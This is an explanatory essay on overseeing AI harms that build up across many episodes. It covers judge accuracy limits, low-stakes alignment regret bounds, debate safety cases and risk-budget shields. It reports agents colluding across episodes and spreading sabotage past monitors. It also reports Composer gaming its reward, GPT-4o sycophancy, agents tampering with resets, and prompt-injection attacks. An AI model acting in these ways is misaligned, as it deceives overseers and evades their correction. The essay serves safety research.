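| Independent bids | 25% of days | 50% | 25% | $40 |
| Always opposite | never | every day | never | $20 |

The seller loses half of the income. But in both markets an agent bids high with probability 1/2 each day, whatever it did on earlier days, so any particular sequence of twenty bids has probability 2⁻²⁰. If each agent's transcripts contain only its own bids, a judge who reads one agent's transcripts can't tell the markets apart, even with years of them.

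A judge who compares the two agents' transcripts can do it within a month. In the honest market the bids are opposite on half the days, so the probability of opposite bids twenty days in a row is 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million.

This is strong evidence but not proof, because an honest pair could by luck do anything the rigged pair does. Independence is therefore not a k-safety property for any k. The strength of the evidence also depends on how many pairs the judge checks. 1,500 honest agents form about 1.1 million pairs, and at least one pair will probably show twenty opposite days by chance. Ten more days of records would cut the expected number of such pairs from about one to about 0.001.

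The example depends on how little each transcript contains. If the agent's record included the prices it paid, the judge would eventually notice that it never paid $100. The shared coin might also appear in a record of the agent's reasoning. Logging more in each episode may therefore be the easiest remedy, though the prices help only because each one reveals what the other agent bid.

### What a single transcript can tell a judge

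Most real cases lie between the rigged auction, where one agent's transcripts reveal nothing, and a burglary in plain view. *The Oversight Gap* (Xu, 2026) measures where a case lies using the total variation distance TV(P₀, P₁), where P₀ is the distribution of transcripts when a system behaves well and P₁ is the distribution when it misbehaves. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that P₀ and P₁ assign to the same set of transcripts. It is 0 if the distributions are identical and 1 if they do not overlap.

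Xu scores a judge by balanced accuracy, the average of the share of bad transcripts it blocks and the share of good ones it approves. Guessing scores 50%. For any judge who sees one transcript,

balanced accuracy ≤ ½ + ½ TV(P₀, P₁).

The proof is short. If A is the set of transcripts that the judge approves, the judge's balanced accuracy is ½ + ½[P₀(A) − P₁(A)], and by definition the difference in the brackets can't exceed TV. In the auction, TV is 0, so no judge can do better than 50%. The inequality is classical, as Xu acknowledges, but the comparison with what AI judges actually achieve is new.

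For that, Xu needed cases in which TV is known exactly. In these cases, an assistant serves many customers on shared machines, and a user asks it for one of 40 kinds of personal detail, each with four interchangeable values. A program picks two of the four values and assigns one to the user and the other to another customer by coin toss. The assistant gives the user's own value in a clean session and the other customer's value in a leak. Each value is as likely to appear in a clean session as in a leak, so TV = 0. To make some leaks visible, Xu replaced a share λ of the leaked values with values of the wrong kind, such as a blood type when the user had asked for a delivery address, which makes TV exactly λ.

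Nine language models served as judges, from Llama-3.1-8B to GPT-4o and Claude Sonnet 4. At TV = 0 they all scored about 50%, as they had to. At TV = 1 a 20-line program scored 100%, but the models averaged only 60.9%, and the best reached 70%. Much of this gap arose because the prompt didn't specify what to look for. When Xu added one sentence asking whether the value was of the right kind, the average of seven models rose from 58.9% to 83.8%. The same sentence made no difference at TV = 0.

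All nine models were already old when the paper came out. Newer ones would presumably distinguish a blood type from an address, but they would still score 50% on the invisible leaks.

Xu then tested what does help with invisible leaks. Some judges got a second run of the same request with other customers' data changed, and some got the user's true value. Xu also varied whether the judge had an explicit rule to block the session if the values differed. The average scores were:

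| What the judge had | Without the rule | With the rule |
|---|---|---|
| One transcript | 50.5% | 50.4% (the judge imagined the second run) |
| Two actual runs | 65.8% | 90.0% |
| The user's true value (six models) | 68.2% | 100% |

When the models imagined the second run, the imagined value matched the real one 1.2% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing, mostly because the models repeated the value they had already seen. When Xu let them answer that they couldn't verify the session, they did so only 12.6% of the time.

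The same pattern appeared in other settings. Lengthening the sessions from 2 to 64 turns left the single-transcript score at about 50%. In a test with a real flaw in the memory cache of production server software, judges scored 51.0% with one transcript and 92.6% with two runs and the rule. Xu also tested sycophancy, where a model's verdict follows the user's stated opinion. The second run reversed that opinion. Scores were again about 50% with one transcript and averaged 83.9% with two runs and the rule, but GPT-4o-mini stayed at 50%, so a method that works for one kind of harm can fail for another.

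These results strongly support the view that what a judge sees can matter more than how clever the judge is. They also show that leaks are a convenient test case, because the overseer can expose one by changing only the other customers' data and repeating a short request. Rerunning three months of a coding agent's work is much harder, and it isn't obvious what the overseer should change. Xu adds that a system might detect the reruns and behave well only in those.

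Randomness makes comparisons harder too. A language model can phrase the same answer in many ways, so two runs may differ even when nothing has leaked. Xu proves that if the clean and leaking distributions allow the same responses, no finite number of reruns can prove a leak. To detect a difference of ε between them, an overseer needs on the order of 1/ε² reruns, or roughly ten thousand for a difference of one percentage point. Comparing a single fact and ignoring the wording takes far fewer reruns. Judges who compared only the stated value scored 88.4% with two runs and 99.3% with four.

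For an earlier version of the benchmark, Xu wrote the values by hand and asked two leading language models to confirm that a single transcript couldn't reveal the leak. They approved all 40 cases. A simple statistical test then showed that the leaked value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs, so a judge could beat chance by suspecting the larger numbers. Correcting this flaw overturned three of Xu's findings. Designers who need to know whether single transcripts are enough to detect a particular harm probably shouldn't settle the question by asking an AI judge.

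### Treating the whole deployment as one episode

The designers decide where an episode ends. If a harm spreads over a thousand episodes, they could treat them all as one long episode and let the judge read the whole transcript. That transcript would contain both halves of the vault code and both agents' bids.

Clarkson and Schneider proved that every k-safety hyperproperty of a system S corresponds to an ordinary safety property of Sᵏ, a system made of k copies of S running side by side. S satisfies the hyperproperty exactly when Sᵏ satisfies the safety property. Engineers already use this idea. Finkbeiner describes a tool that builds k copies of a circuit, adds another circuit that recognizes violations, and passes the result to a standard checker for single runs.

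So whether a harm exists only across episodes depends on how long an episode is. But in Christiano's plan, a catastrophe label has to guide training before the harm happens as well as define harm correctly, and a very long episode makes that guidance difficult.

If a company treats a whole deployment as one episode, the label comes too late, because the judge can't finish reading until the deployment is over. The company also gets only one label to learn from, instead of the million it would get from judging a million short episodes separately, and it may not survive a bad outcome.

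Christiano's judge can also label invented transcripts, so the designers could train on simulated deployments instead, but the dangerous ones would be hard to find. If each episode can go n ways, a deployment of T episodes can go n^T ways. Even the two bidders, each making one binary choice per day, have about a trillion possible joint records after twenty days. The adversary searching for dangerous cases has to invent months of plausible events, including what other people and other AI systems do, before the judge has anything to label.

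A monitor can check real episodes as they arrive, so no one has to invent them. According to Finkbeiner, if the number of runs isn't fixed in advance, a basic monitor stores every run and compares each new one with combinations of earlier ones. A million episodes contain about half a trillion pairs, and far more groups of three. Better data structures and symmetries reduce the work, and some methods store constraints on future runs instead of the runs already seen.

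A compromise is to read episodes in well-chosen groups. Twenty days of bids from two agents in the same auction fit in a small file, which a judge could read long before the seller is ruined. A judge could also read together all the changes an agent makes to one codebase. Experiments that pool evidence over many transcripts rely on such groups. But someone has to choose the groups, and a saboteur who knows how they are chosen can spread the damage across them.

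### Flagging anything that could be part of a harm

The designers could also keep the episodes short and make the judge stricter, so that it flags every transcript that could belong to some harmful set. A system that passes then can't produce any harmful set across episodes, because it would have to produce transcripts that the judge flags. The merging proof is no obstacle, because the two systems that each reveal half of the vault code both fail.

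The judge would have to flag every transcript in the auction, because every sequence of bids has an exact opposite and so could be half of a rigged pair.

Flagging one member of each harmful set is enough. Someone guarding a code in ten parts can let nine circulate freely and keep the tenth secret. This is easy when every version of the harm needs the same ingredient. Keeping an AI system's most dangerous powers behind a single request follows the same idea. Slow sabotage is harder to stop this way, because a saboteur who can't weaken one security check can weaken another.

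Clarkson and Schneider give a milder example of this drawback. A service that has to keep its mean response time below one second could instead keep every response below one second. This guarantees a low enough mean, and anyone can check the limit one run at a time. But the stricter rule forbids a service that answers in a tenth of a second 99 times out of 100 and takes ten seconds once, even though its mean is about 0.2 seconds.

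Xu measured a similar drawback, although in those tests the judges compared two runs, and the assistant's reply contained both the detail the user had asked for and another fact mentioned in passing. Either could contain a leak. One rule was for judges to compare only the requested detail, and the other was to block the session if anything differed.

| Rule | Caught leaks in the requested detail | Caught leaks in the passing remark | Blocked clean sessions |
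|---|---|---|---|
| Compare the requested detail | 99.7% | 1.4% | 0.9% |
| Block on any difference | 100% | 90.4% | 75.7% |

Xu also has a theorem about this trade-off. Suppose a reply has m places where a leak could show, all equally likely, and each of them varies harmlessly between runs with probability q. Checking more places catches more leaks but raises more false alarms. The best number to check is about 1/q when q is small, however long the reply is. As m grows, even the best choice falls towards guessing, with a balanced accuracy of roughly

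½ + 1/(2eqm), where e ≈ 2.718.

With a hundred places and q = 10%, that is about 52%. The formula assumes that the harmless variations are independent, which they often won't be. An overseer who can't shorten the replies can still focus on lowering q. Two honest replies nearly always differ in their wording but hardly ever in the appointment time, so a judge can reasonably check many more facts than sentences.

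## The view that spread-out harm can be corrected by continued training

If a harm needs thousands of episodes to add up, the people running the system have thousands of chances to correct it. Suppose a coding agent weakens a security check in one task out of fifty. If the agent gets a lower reward each time it does this, it will gradually do it less, and nobody has to decide whether any single weakened check was a catastrophe.

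Christiano made this idea precise in *Low-stakes alignment* (2021). He calls a situation low-stakes if people care very little about any small number of decisions, and care only about average behaviour over periods much longer than it takes to collect new data and retrain. Some researchers call harm done in a few decisions "concentrated" and harm spread over many "diffuse". Anthropic's February 2026 sabotage risk report similarly separates "targeted" sabotage of safety research from "diffuse" underperformance on it.

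In the 2016 plan, an adversary had to invent every dangerous situation before the agent met it. In a low-stakes setting, the designers can instead train on the situations that come up. When the work changes, the system may do badly for a while, but retraining on the new cases fixes that before the losses become serious.

The low-stakes condition doesn't depend on what the AI wants. It can hold even if a system is trying to take over, as long as all the AI systems in the world together can't corrupt the training process or seize resources before people can retrain them. An AI that secretly takes control of its datacenter in one episode breaks the condition. Christiano's plan was to solve the low-stakes problem first and deal with catastrophes separately.

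### The regret bound

Suppose the system makes T decisions, with outputs y₁, y₂, …, y_T. Let U_t(y) be the expected total utility if the system outputs y at step t and an aligned model, one that does what people want, makes every later decision. Christiano needs two more numbers:

- ρ is the most that any single decision can change U_t.
- k is the latency, the number of decisions the system makes before its designers can retrain it on the results of earlier ones.

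The goal is a total utility within O(ρk√T) of what an aligned model would achieve, where O(…) means "up to a constant factor".

To see why this might be possible, let y*_t be the aligned model's output at step t. The quantities U_t(y_t) and U_{t+1}(y*_{t+1}) are equal, because in both cases the system makes its own choice at step t and an aligned model takes over afterwards. The total regret therefore splits into one difference per decision:

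U₁(y*₁) − U_T(y_T) = Σ_t [U_t(y*_t) − U_t(y_t)].

Suppose an aligned model would earn 100 over three decisions. If the system's first decision lowers the expected total by 2, to 98, its second leaves it unchanged, and its third lowers it by 3, to 95, the regret is 5, the sum of these reductions.

What remains is to keep the average cost per decision low, which is a standard problem in online learning. The usual method, gradient descent, changes the model's parameters slightly after each decision, in the direction that would have reduced the loss. If D is the distance from the starting parameters to the aligned model's, G is the largest possible gradient and η is the step size, the total regret with k = 1 is at most

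D²/(2η) + ηG²T/2.

Larger steps reduce the first term, which comes from starting far from the right model, but increase the second, which comes from overreacting to individual decisions. The best choice of η makes their sum DG√T, so the regret per decision shrinks as T grows.

This proof requires the loss to be convex, meaning that its graph over the parameters is shaped like a bowl. In that case, whenever the current model does worse than the aligned one, the downhill direction points at least partly towards the aligned one. Neural networks don't have convex losses, so the proof doesn't apply to them.

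Christiano didn't think it mattered much if training can't find the best model. He argued that this should hurt aligned and unaligned models alike, so the fair comparison is with the best model training can find. He also argued that any satisfactory alignment method already has to explain why an aligned model isn't much harder to find than an unaligned one. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) was more cautious in its 2025 research agenda. It noted that learning theory guarantees near-optimal results "only if everything is convex", and hoped for theories that apply more closely to real neural networks.

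The strength of the bound depends heavily on the latency. With ρ = 1 and T = 1,000,000, the most a system can lose is 1,000,000. Ignoring constants, a latency of 10 gives a gap of 1 × 10 × 1,000 = 10,000, or 1% of that total. A latency of 10,000 gives a gap of 10,000,000, which is ten times the most the system can lose, so the bound guarantees nothing. In general, a latency of k gives a gap of k/√T of the total, and the bound is uninformative until the system has made more than k² decisions.

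Since k counts decisions, not hours, a popular product can have a huge latency even if its engineers work fast. RLinf's *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment* (2025) reports that a code completion model from the software company Cursor handles over 400 million requests a day. According to ZenML, Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a new version and collect enough data for the next training step. The model handles 25 to 33 million requests in that time. Taken literally, the bound would be uninformative for this model until people had used it for over four thousand years.

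That is too pessimistic, since learning theorists have better bounds for delayed feedback, and a programmer can ignore a bad suggestion. But the formula shows that running more copies of a system at once increases the damage it can do before retraining, even on the same retraining schedule.

### Harm that comes in one last piece

Not every harm that takes many episodes is low-stakes under this definition. Stealing a thousand dollars at a time is low-stakes, because each theft costs about a thousand dollars, but revealing the vault code in two halves is not. Revealing the first half costs nothing, because U_t is calculated as if every later decision were aligned, which would keep the second half secret. Revealing the second half then costs the whole contents of the vault. The costs still add up correctly, but ρ is now the value of the vault.

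Software has a similar problem when two pieces of code, each fine alone, make conflicting assumptions and together create a security hole. The hole appears only when the second piece is added, and a reviewer has to know about the first to see it.

Christiano's argument allows this, because U_t depends on the state of the whole world rather than on one transcript. But companies often use rewards that depend on much less. In the rigged auction, a reward based on one agent's bids would have the same distribution as in the honest market, so no amount of retraining on it would help the seller.

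### What the training signal has to notice

The argument assumes that designers can compute U_t, or at least estimate it without bias. Christiano conceded that they can't compute it, because the best decision may depend on facts that nobody learns until years later. He settled for the weaker aim that the system should do as well in expectation as an aligned model, given what people can know at the time.

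Random errors in the signal aren't a serious problem because they mostly cancel over a million decisions, with the same act rated too high on some days and too low on others. Systematic errors accumulate. If the signal always omits a harm of size b, the system can do that harm at each of T decisions, for a total loss of bT. For example, if small thefts never lower the reward, the system can go on stealing, and the regret measured by that reward may still be close to zero.

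Christiano knew that the low-stakes setting could be dangerous. He imagined a world with so many safeguards that any big change has to happen in tiny pieces over thousands of days. If humans can't understand what AI is doing in that world, it could still do enormous damage through many small changes.

So this view depends on getting the objective right instead of the label. That is easier in some ways, because nobody has to choose the point at which a loss becomes a catastrophe (a loss of a thousand dollars counts as a thousand dollars), and training can tolerate a judge that is wrong quite often. But the judge now has to notice small differences in ordinary work that a judge looking for catastrophes would rightly pass.

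Some companies already train on live use, which gives some idea of how well continued training works. *Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues) describes how Cursor retrains its coding agent, Composer, on users' reactions as often as every five hours. In one comparison, the agent's edits stayed in the codebase 2.28% more often after this training, and users sent dissatisfied follow-ups 3.13% less often.

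Composer also learned to exploit gaps in the reward. Cursor had been discarding examples in which the agent made an invalid call to a tool, such as a command to read a file. The agent learned to make broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail, so that it avoided a bad score. Later it learned to ask clarifying questions instead of making risky edits, because it couldn't lose reward for code it hadn't written. The engineers caught this second behavior through monitoring and changed the reward.

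Jackson and colleagues argue that such tricks are harder to get away with in real use than in a simulation, because real users want their work done and will complain. This is a good argument when users notice the harm. But when an edit weakens a security check, the code still runs, so the user is happy and the edit stays in the codebase.

The training signal can also reward the harmful behaviour. In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o that made the model flatter users, validate their doubts and encourage impulsive actions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that the update added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Tests before release generally looked good, as did a trial with a small number of users. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but the company released it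 anyway.

OpenAI began to withdraw the update three days after finishing the release. The stakes were low in the sense that the company could undo the change before it had run for long. But more training on the same signal would presumably have made the model more sycophantic. People at both OpenAI and Cursor corrected their problems by looking at something other than the reward.

Waiting longer before giving feedback can improve the training signal. Jackson and colleagues expect that as agents take on longer tasks, users will respond less often but judge a finished result instead of a single edit. A school could wait for the exam before rewarding an AI tutor, and would then measure learning instead of satisfaction. But the tutor would keep teaching in the old way until then, so a better signal may delay the correction.

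Training can also make the remaining errors harder to find. Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026), in *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, point out that training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers catch and leaves the ones they miss. They accept that continued training is a promising way to handle changing conditions, but they worry that the training signal may be wrong in the same direction every time.

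Christiano now has a similar worry. In *One of AI's most careful thinkers finally sounds the alarm* (Christiano and Wiblin, 2026), Wiblin summarizes him as saying that current training produces models that aim for high scores, and that models penalized for cheating sometimes learn to cheat more cleverly.

### A safety case that uses the condition

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) argues that safety cases for AI alignment tend to justify a finished system at the point of release, while older safety-critical industries use them to manage hazards throughout a system's life. A safety case based on low stakes must also cover the period after release, because it depends on training that continues during use.

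*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) gives the most detailed example. In it, an AI agent does research inside an AI company and might sabotage that research, for instance by faking results. The agent works in an offline datacenter for a fixed period, such as 12 hours, and sends back something like a research paper. The company then resets the datacenter.

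The company trains the agent through debate, in which two AI systems argue about an answer and a simulated human judge decides who is right. The hope is that honesty is the winning strategy. The sketch makes four claims:

1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game well.
2. An agent that plays well gives wrong answers in at most a small fraction ε′ of cases.
3. Continued training keeps the error rate below a slightly higher limit, ε, during use.
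4. An agent with that error rate can't cause an unacceptable outcome.

The third and fourth claims both need low stakes. In a footnote, Buhl and colleagues also give a version of Christiano's bound for a system that still makes some errors after training:

O(ρk√T + ρε′T).

The first term is the familiar cost of adapting, and the second is the cost of errors that training doesn't remove. With ρ = 1, k = 10 and ε′ = 1%, and again ignoring constants, the two compare as follows:

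| Decisions (T) | Cost of adapting | Cost of remaining errors | Share of total at stake |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 100 | 11% |
| 1,000,000 | 10,000 | 10,000 | 2% |
| 100,000,000 | 100,000 | 1,000,000 | 1.1% |

After a million decisions the remaining errors dominate, and their share never falls below 1% however long training continues. Whether 1% is acceptable depends on what the errors are. Buhl and colleagues assume that each error does as much harm as the setting allows, and argue that the agent would still need some minimum number of bad actions, Z, to sabotage the research.

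Suppose the agent takes 10,000 actions in one run, with an error rate of 0.1%, and needs 30 bad actions to succeed. It will make ten errors on average. If the errors are independent, the chance of 30 or more is about one in four million.

But a capable system might choose when to fail. UK AISI notes that standard learning theory treats the failures as random, while the worst case for safety is an AI that controls them strategically. If the 0.1% error rate is only an average over a hundred runs, the agent can make a thousand errors in total and could put 30 of them into one run.

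Errors can also build up across runs. The calculation covers a single run, and the company resets the datacenter between runs so that each one starts again. Buhl and colleagues list several ways this could fail. The agent might interfere with the reset, copies of it might coordinate without communicating because they reason alike, or it might do its damage over a long time by filling its papers with statements that are true but slightly misleading. So although the sketch starts from low stakes, it doesn't rely on continued training alone to stop slow sabotage.

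They conclude that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. Among other things, nobody yet knows how to guarantee that the agent won't avoid certain strategies in training to keep them from being reinforced.

Whether research is low-stakes is also debatable. Three of the sketch's four authors later wrote *Automated alignment is harder than you think* with Bowkis. The paper considers a company that uses AI agents to study whether their successor is safe. Ten papers might each provide some evidence that it is, but all rest on the same mistaken assumption. No single paper does much harm, but together they could lead the company to release a dangerous system. The company makes that decision once and may not get a chance to correct it.

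Anthropic has responded by limiting what it automates. Its automated researchers, built with Claude Opus 4.8, try to fix one alignment failure at a time, and an objective benchmark measures whether each fix works. This avoids relying on a fallible human judge, though someone still has to decide how well the benchmark predicts behaviour in real use.

### Choices that the reward leaves open

Even an accurate reward can leave room for sabotage. There are many good ways to write a program, and a misaligned AI could always choose one that makes a later attack easier. *Unexploitable search*, a 2025 post from UK AISI's alignment researchers, describes this as a problem for low-stakes settings in particular, because the AI can pursue a hidden aim across many tasks while doing well on each.

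One commenter objected that the problem is narrower than it looks. If a person could recognize the flaw once someone pointed it out, they would favour the answer without it when comparing two answers, and the reward could include such comparisons. A reply in the same discussion argued that the problem remains if a judge can recognize any catastrophe that happens in one step but not one that the AI sets up over many steps, for example because no reviewer sees all the earlier actions.

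*Unexploitable search* proposes to make the AI choose at random among equally good answers, using a game between two AI systems, Alice and Bob. Bob secretly picks a rule that marks some answers as "evil", and Alice then gives an answer. Alice wins if the rule doesn't mark her answer. If it does, Bob wins only if he can produce a similarly good answer that the rule doesn't mark. Alice can't predict the rule, so her best strategy is to spread her choices evenly over all the good answers.

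If every harmful answer has a nearby harmless one with a similar reward, at least half of Alice's answers will then be harmless. The same commenter thought this was far too weak, and worried that the game might push an honest Alice to give harmful answers to avoid being predictable. The reply was that there are far more rules about harmless features of an answer than about harmful ones, and that for spread-out harm it may be enough to stop Alice from serving the same hidden aim every time.

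How much continued training helps depends on the harm. Suppose Alice completes a thousand tasks, each with one harmful and one harmless solution of equal quality. If an attack needs at least 900 of the harmful solutions, choosing at random makes the attack practically impossible. But if each harmful solution is a security check weak enough to let an intruder in without the others, choosing at random still leaves about 500 of them.

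### Stakes that rise with training

Continued training can also undermine the condition it depends on, which is that sabotaging the research takes many bad actions. Buhl and colleagues point out that the agent may become more capable as it trains during use, and may then need fewer. In the earlier illustration, if the number needed falls from 30 to 10 and the error rate stays the same, the chance of successful sabotage in one run rises from about one in four million to more than half.

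Christiano expects stakes to rise more generally. He said in October 2026 that recent incidents, such as AI systems hacking outside companies, had caused "very small-scale harms", but that much more powerful systems could do irreversible damage (BetaKit, *Pioneering safety researcher Paul Christiano unpacks AI’s “dangerous moment”*). A company that relies on low stakes therefore has to keep checking that the stakes are still low, because evidence from an earlier model may not apply to a newer one.

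## The view that each episode should be given an amount of risk instead of a verdict

Continued training reduces a harm after it has started, while a cap can stop the harm before the total gets too large. A company might accept a 1% chance of disaster over a year, or a million dollars of damage, and let each episode use up part of that risk budget. When the budget runs out, the system stops or a human takes over.

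Under a risk budget, a thousand-dollar theft that a judge looking for catastrophes would allow uses up a thousand dollars of the budget. The designers have to measure how much risk each episode contributes and know how those contributions combine. They also have to keep a running total across episodes, or the system can use its full budget in every one.

### Privacy budgets

Data privacy already works this way. Suppose a hospital answers statistical questions about its patients and adds random noise to each answer. An answer is ε-differentially private if changing one patient's record changes the probability of any possible answer by a factor of at most e^ε. With ε = 0.1 the factor is about 1.1, so someone trying to find out whether a patient has diabetes learns very little from one answer.

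Over k answers the factors multiply to at most e^(kε), so the total leak is at most kε. *Composition Theorems for Multiple Differential Privacy Constraints* (2026) credits this simple bound to Dwork and colleagues. For a hundred answers at ε = 0.1, the bound is 10, or a factor of about 22,000, which guarantees hardly any protection.

But the simple bound assumes that every answer leaks as much as it can in the same direction. In practice the noise makes some answers point towards the truth and others away from it, so much of the leak cancels out. The advanced composition theorem takes advantage of this. In the form given in *Advances in Differential Privacy and Differentially Private Machine Learning* (2024), it is

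total leak ≤ ε√(2k ln(1/δ)) + kε(e^ε − 1),

where δ is a failure allowance, a small probability that the bound doesn't hold. The term on the right limits the average leak, and the square-root term allows for bad luck. With ε = 0.1, k = 100 and δ = 10⁻⁵, they come to 4.80 for bad luck and 1.05 for the average, for a total of about 5.85. That is a factor of about 350 instead of 22,000.

| Answers | Leak per answer (ε) | Simple bound | Advanced bound (δ = 10⁻⁵) |
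|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.1 | 1 | 1.62 |
| 100 | 0.1 | 10 | 5.85 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 100 | 5.80 |

The simple bound is better for a few answers but much worse for many. The hospital can give a hundred times as many answers for about the same total leakage if each one leaks a tenth as much. *Composition of Differential Privacy & Privacy Amplification by Subsampling* (2022) expresses this in terms of noise, which for k answers has to grow with √k instead of k. It also gives a slightly tighter formula, which lowers 5.85 to 5.30.

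These bounds hold even if a hostile questioner chooses each question after seeing all the earlier answers. A slow saboteur gets past a judge by planning across episodes, but planning doesn't help here because ε limits how much each answer leaks, whatever the questioner already knows.

The hospital also has a big advantage over anyone who oversees an AI agent, because it sets ε itself by deciding how much noise to add. An overseer usually has to estimate each episode's risk, and if the estimates are always too low, the actual total can pass the cap without anyone noticing.

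### Multiplying chances of survival

Plaut and colleagues keep a similar account for catastrophes. In each round t of their model, an agent sees an input x_t and either acts or asks a mentor what to do. The payoff μ_t is the probability of getting through that round without a catastrophe, given that none has happened yet. The probability of surviving all T rounds is the product

μ₁ × μ₂ × … × μ_T.

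The rounds don't have to be independent, because each probability already assumes survival up to that point.

Hardly any judge would object to a round with a survival probability of 0.9999. But the chance of getting through 10,000 such rounds without a catastrophe is 0.9999^10,000, or about 37%. To raise that to 99%, the risk per round has to fall to about one in a million.

The agent can't observe these probabilities, so it learns only from what the mentor would do. Its regret is the mentor's probability of survival minus its own. Plaut and colleagues want the total regret to approach zero as T grows, while the agent asks for help in a smaller and smaller share of rounds. This goal is much stricter than the O(ρk√T) bound for low-stakes settings, which allows the total loss to keep growing as long as the average falls.

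The agent also has to know when it can reuse old advice. Plaut and colleagues assume "local generalization". If π(x) is the mentor's action for input x, then for any other input x′,

|μ_t(x, π(x)) − μ_t(x, π(x′))| ≤ L‖x − x′‖.

Using the advice for x′ in situation x changes the chance of survival by at most L times the distance between the two situations. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of 3 mm and 3.1 mm spots on an X-ray, which probably carry similar risks of cancer.

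Even with this assumption, the problem cannot be solved in general. Plaut and colleagues proved that if the share of rounds in which it asks for help approaches zero, the agent's worst-case regret approaches 1, meaning that the mentor is perfectly safe and the agent is almost certain to cause a catastrophe.

The proof divides the possible inputs into many small sections, and advice about one section doesn't help with the others. Suppose there are a million rounds, 10,000 equally likely sections and two possible actions, with L = 1, and the agent asks only 1,000 questions. It asks nothing about at least 9,000 sections, so it has to guess there and is wrong about half the time. Each wrong guess carries a risk of disaster of at most one in 20,000, and one in 40,000 on average, so a judge would pass it. But the agent makes about 450,000 wrong guesses, and its chance of avoiding disaster in all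 of them is about one in 77,000.

The agent can do well if the mentor's policy comes from a class that is simple enough to learn. Plaut and colleagues measure this by the class's VC dimension d, which is roughly the largest number of inputs for which the class contains every possible combination of actions. If d is finite and the inputs are reasonably spread out, they have an algorithm whose expected regret is at most of order

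(dL/σ) · T^(−1/(2n+1)) · log T,

where n is the number of dimensions needed to describe an input and σ measures how spread out the inputs are. The algorithm favours policies that have agreed with the mentor so far, which limits how many mistakes it makes. It also asks for help when an input is too far from those it has asked about, which limits how bad each mistake can be.

The regret approaches zero, but often very slowly. Ignoring the logarithm, halving it takes 8 times as many rounds if n = 1 and about two million times as many if n = 10. The agent also takes a long time to become independent. With n = 10 and a million rounds, and ignoring constants, the original bound allows requests for help in 72% of rounds. The 2025 paper lowers this to 53%.

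For slow sabotage, the most useful version adds the payoffs instead of multiplying them. The regret is the mentor's sum minus the agent's, which Plaut and colleagues interpret as the "total amount of irreversible damage". Each theft or weakened security check can lower the payoff a little, even if none of them counts as a catastrophe. A similar bound holds for this regret, so the total damage beyond what the mentor would have caused also approaches zero. Since the agent never sees the payoffs, the same guarantee covers every measure of damage that satisfies local generalization, so designers don't have to choose one in advance.

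### What the mentor doesn't notice

This guarantee compares the agent only with its mentor. Suppose the mentor is a senior programmer who looks at one task at a time and accepts a weak security check in one task out of fifty, because fixing it never seems worth the delay. An agent that copies the programmer perfectly has zero regret, and after a million tasks it has accepted 20,000 weak checks.

Plaut and colleagues recognize that matching an unsafe mentor is worth little. They think high-stakes applications should have a mentor who is almost always safe, and that it may be better to avoid an application if no such mentor exists. But a mentor can seem almost always safe in single episodes and still miss a harm that builds up over many episodes.

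One remedy is to include some history in the input, such as how many checks the agent has already weakened. The mentor can then object to the fiftieth weak check after accepting the first. But each extra number adds a dimension to the input, and the bound weakens quickly as the number of dimensions, n, grows.

The 2025 paper also covers agents whose actions affect which situations they meet later. It compares the agent with a mentor who starts in the same situation but then acts independently, so the agent gets no credit for coping well with problems it caused. In this harder setting, Plaut and colleagues prove only that the average regret approaches zero, so the total may keep growing.

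### Budgets for AI agents

Several methods from 2026 give AI agents risk budgets directly. *RECREG* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2026) trains two policies, one to do the task and a backup that only tries to stay safe. Before each action, a "shield" calculates the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state if the agent takes that action and the backup takes over afterwards. If this probability is below the step's budget ε_t, the action goes ahead; otherwise, the backup chooses the action. If the backup is safe enough at the start and the step budgets add up to at most ε, the probability of reaching an unsafe state during the whole run is also at most ε.

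An agent that runs indefinitely needs step budgets that shrink fast enough to keep their sum finite. One schedule in the paper gives the first step 61% of ε and the hundredth step 0.006%, so the agent is soon allowed almost no risk at each step.

A running balance is less wasteful, but it can easily count the same danger more than once. If a task has a 1% risk at the very end, subtracting all future risk at each of five steps takes 5% off the balance. Goodall and Belardinelli avoid this by subtracting only the immediate risk of each step.

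They compared their shield with an earlier one, ProbShield, in four small simulated environments, and gave both shields an exact model of each environment. Theirs earned more reward in all four. Its measured safety exceeded the target in three and was slightly below it in the other, at 95.1% against a target of 96%. They attributed the shortfall to sampling error.

When the shield has to learn how the environment works, the theory also requires that dangerous actions can be recognized as dangerous within a fixed number of steps. A submarine that doesn't surface runs out of oxygen within a known time, but the harm from a weakened security check could take any amount of time to appear.

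Budgets for language-model agents rely on rougher measurements. *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety* (Pan, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses rules and a language model to score the danger of each step in a workflow, and subtracts the scores from one shared budget. Before a step, the system samples several possible outcomes and judges the step mainly by the worst ones. Suppose 20 points remain, and one outcome in ten would use up 30 points while the others would use none. The average is only 3 points, but the system rejects the step because the worst outcome would exceed the budget, and it looks for another step.

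Pan and colleagues tested this against attackers who added malicious instructions to the agent's prompt. Across four models, the defense cut the average success rate of the attacks from 77% to 45%. Removing the shared budget raised the rate to 86%, more than removing any other part did. This is good evidence for sharing a budget across steps, although 45% is still high. But the budget covers only one workflow, so a saboteur could use 19 of the 20 points in each of a thousand workflows.

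*SAFETYDRIFT* (Dhodapkar and Pishori, 2026) describes an agent that reads customers' emails, saves the details to a file and emails them outside the company. Each step looks normal, but together they leak data. The paper's monitor tracks the most sensitive data the agent has read, the most powerful tool it has used and whether anyone can undo its actions. Dhodapkar and Pishori used 285 recorded runs to estimate how often agents move from one risk level to another, which gives the probability of a violation within the next few steps.

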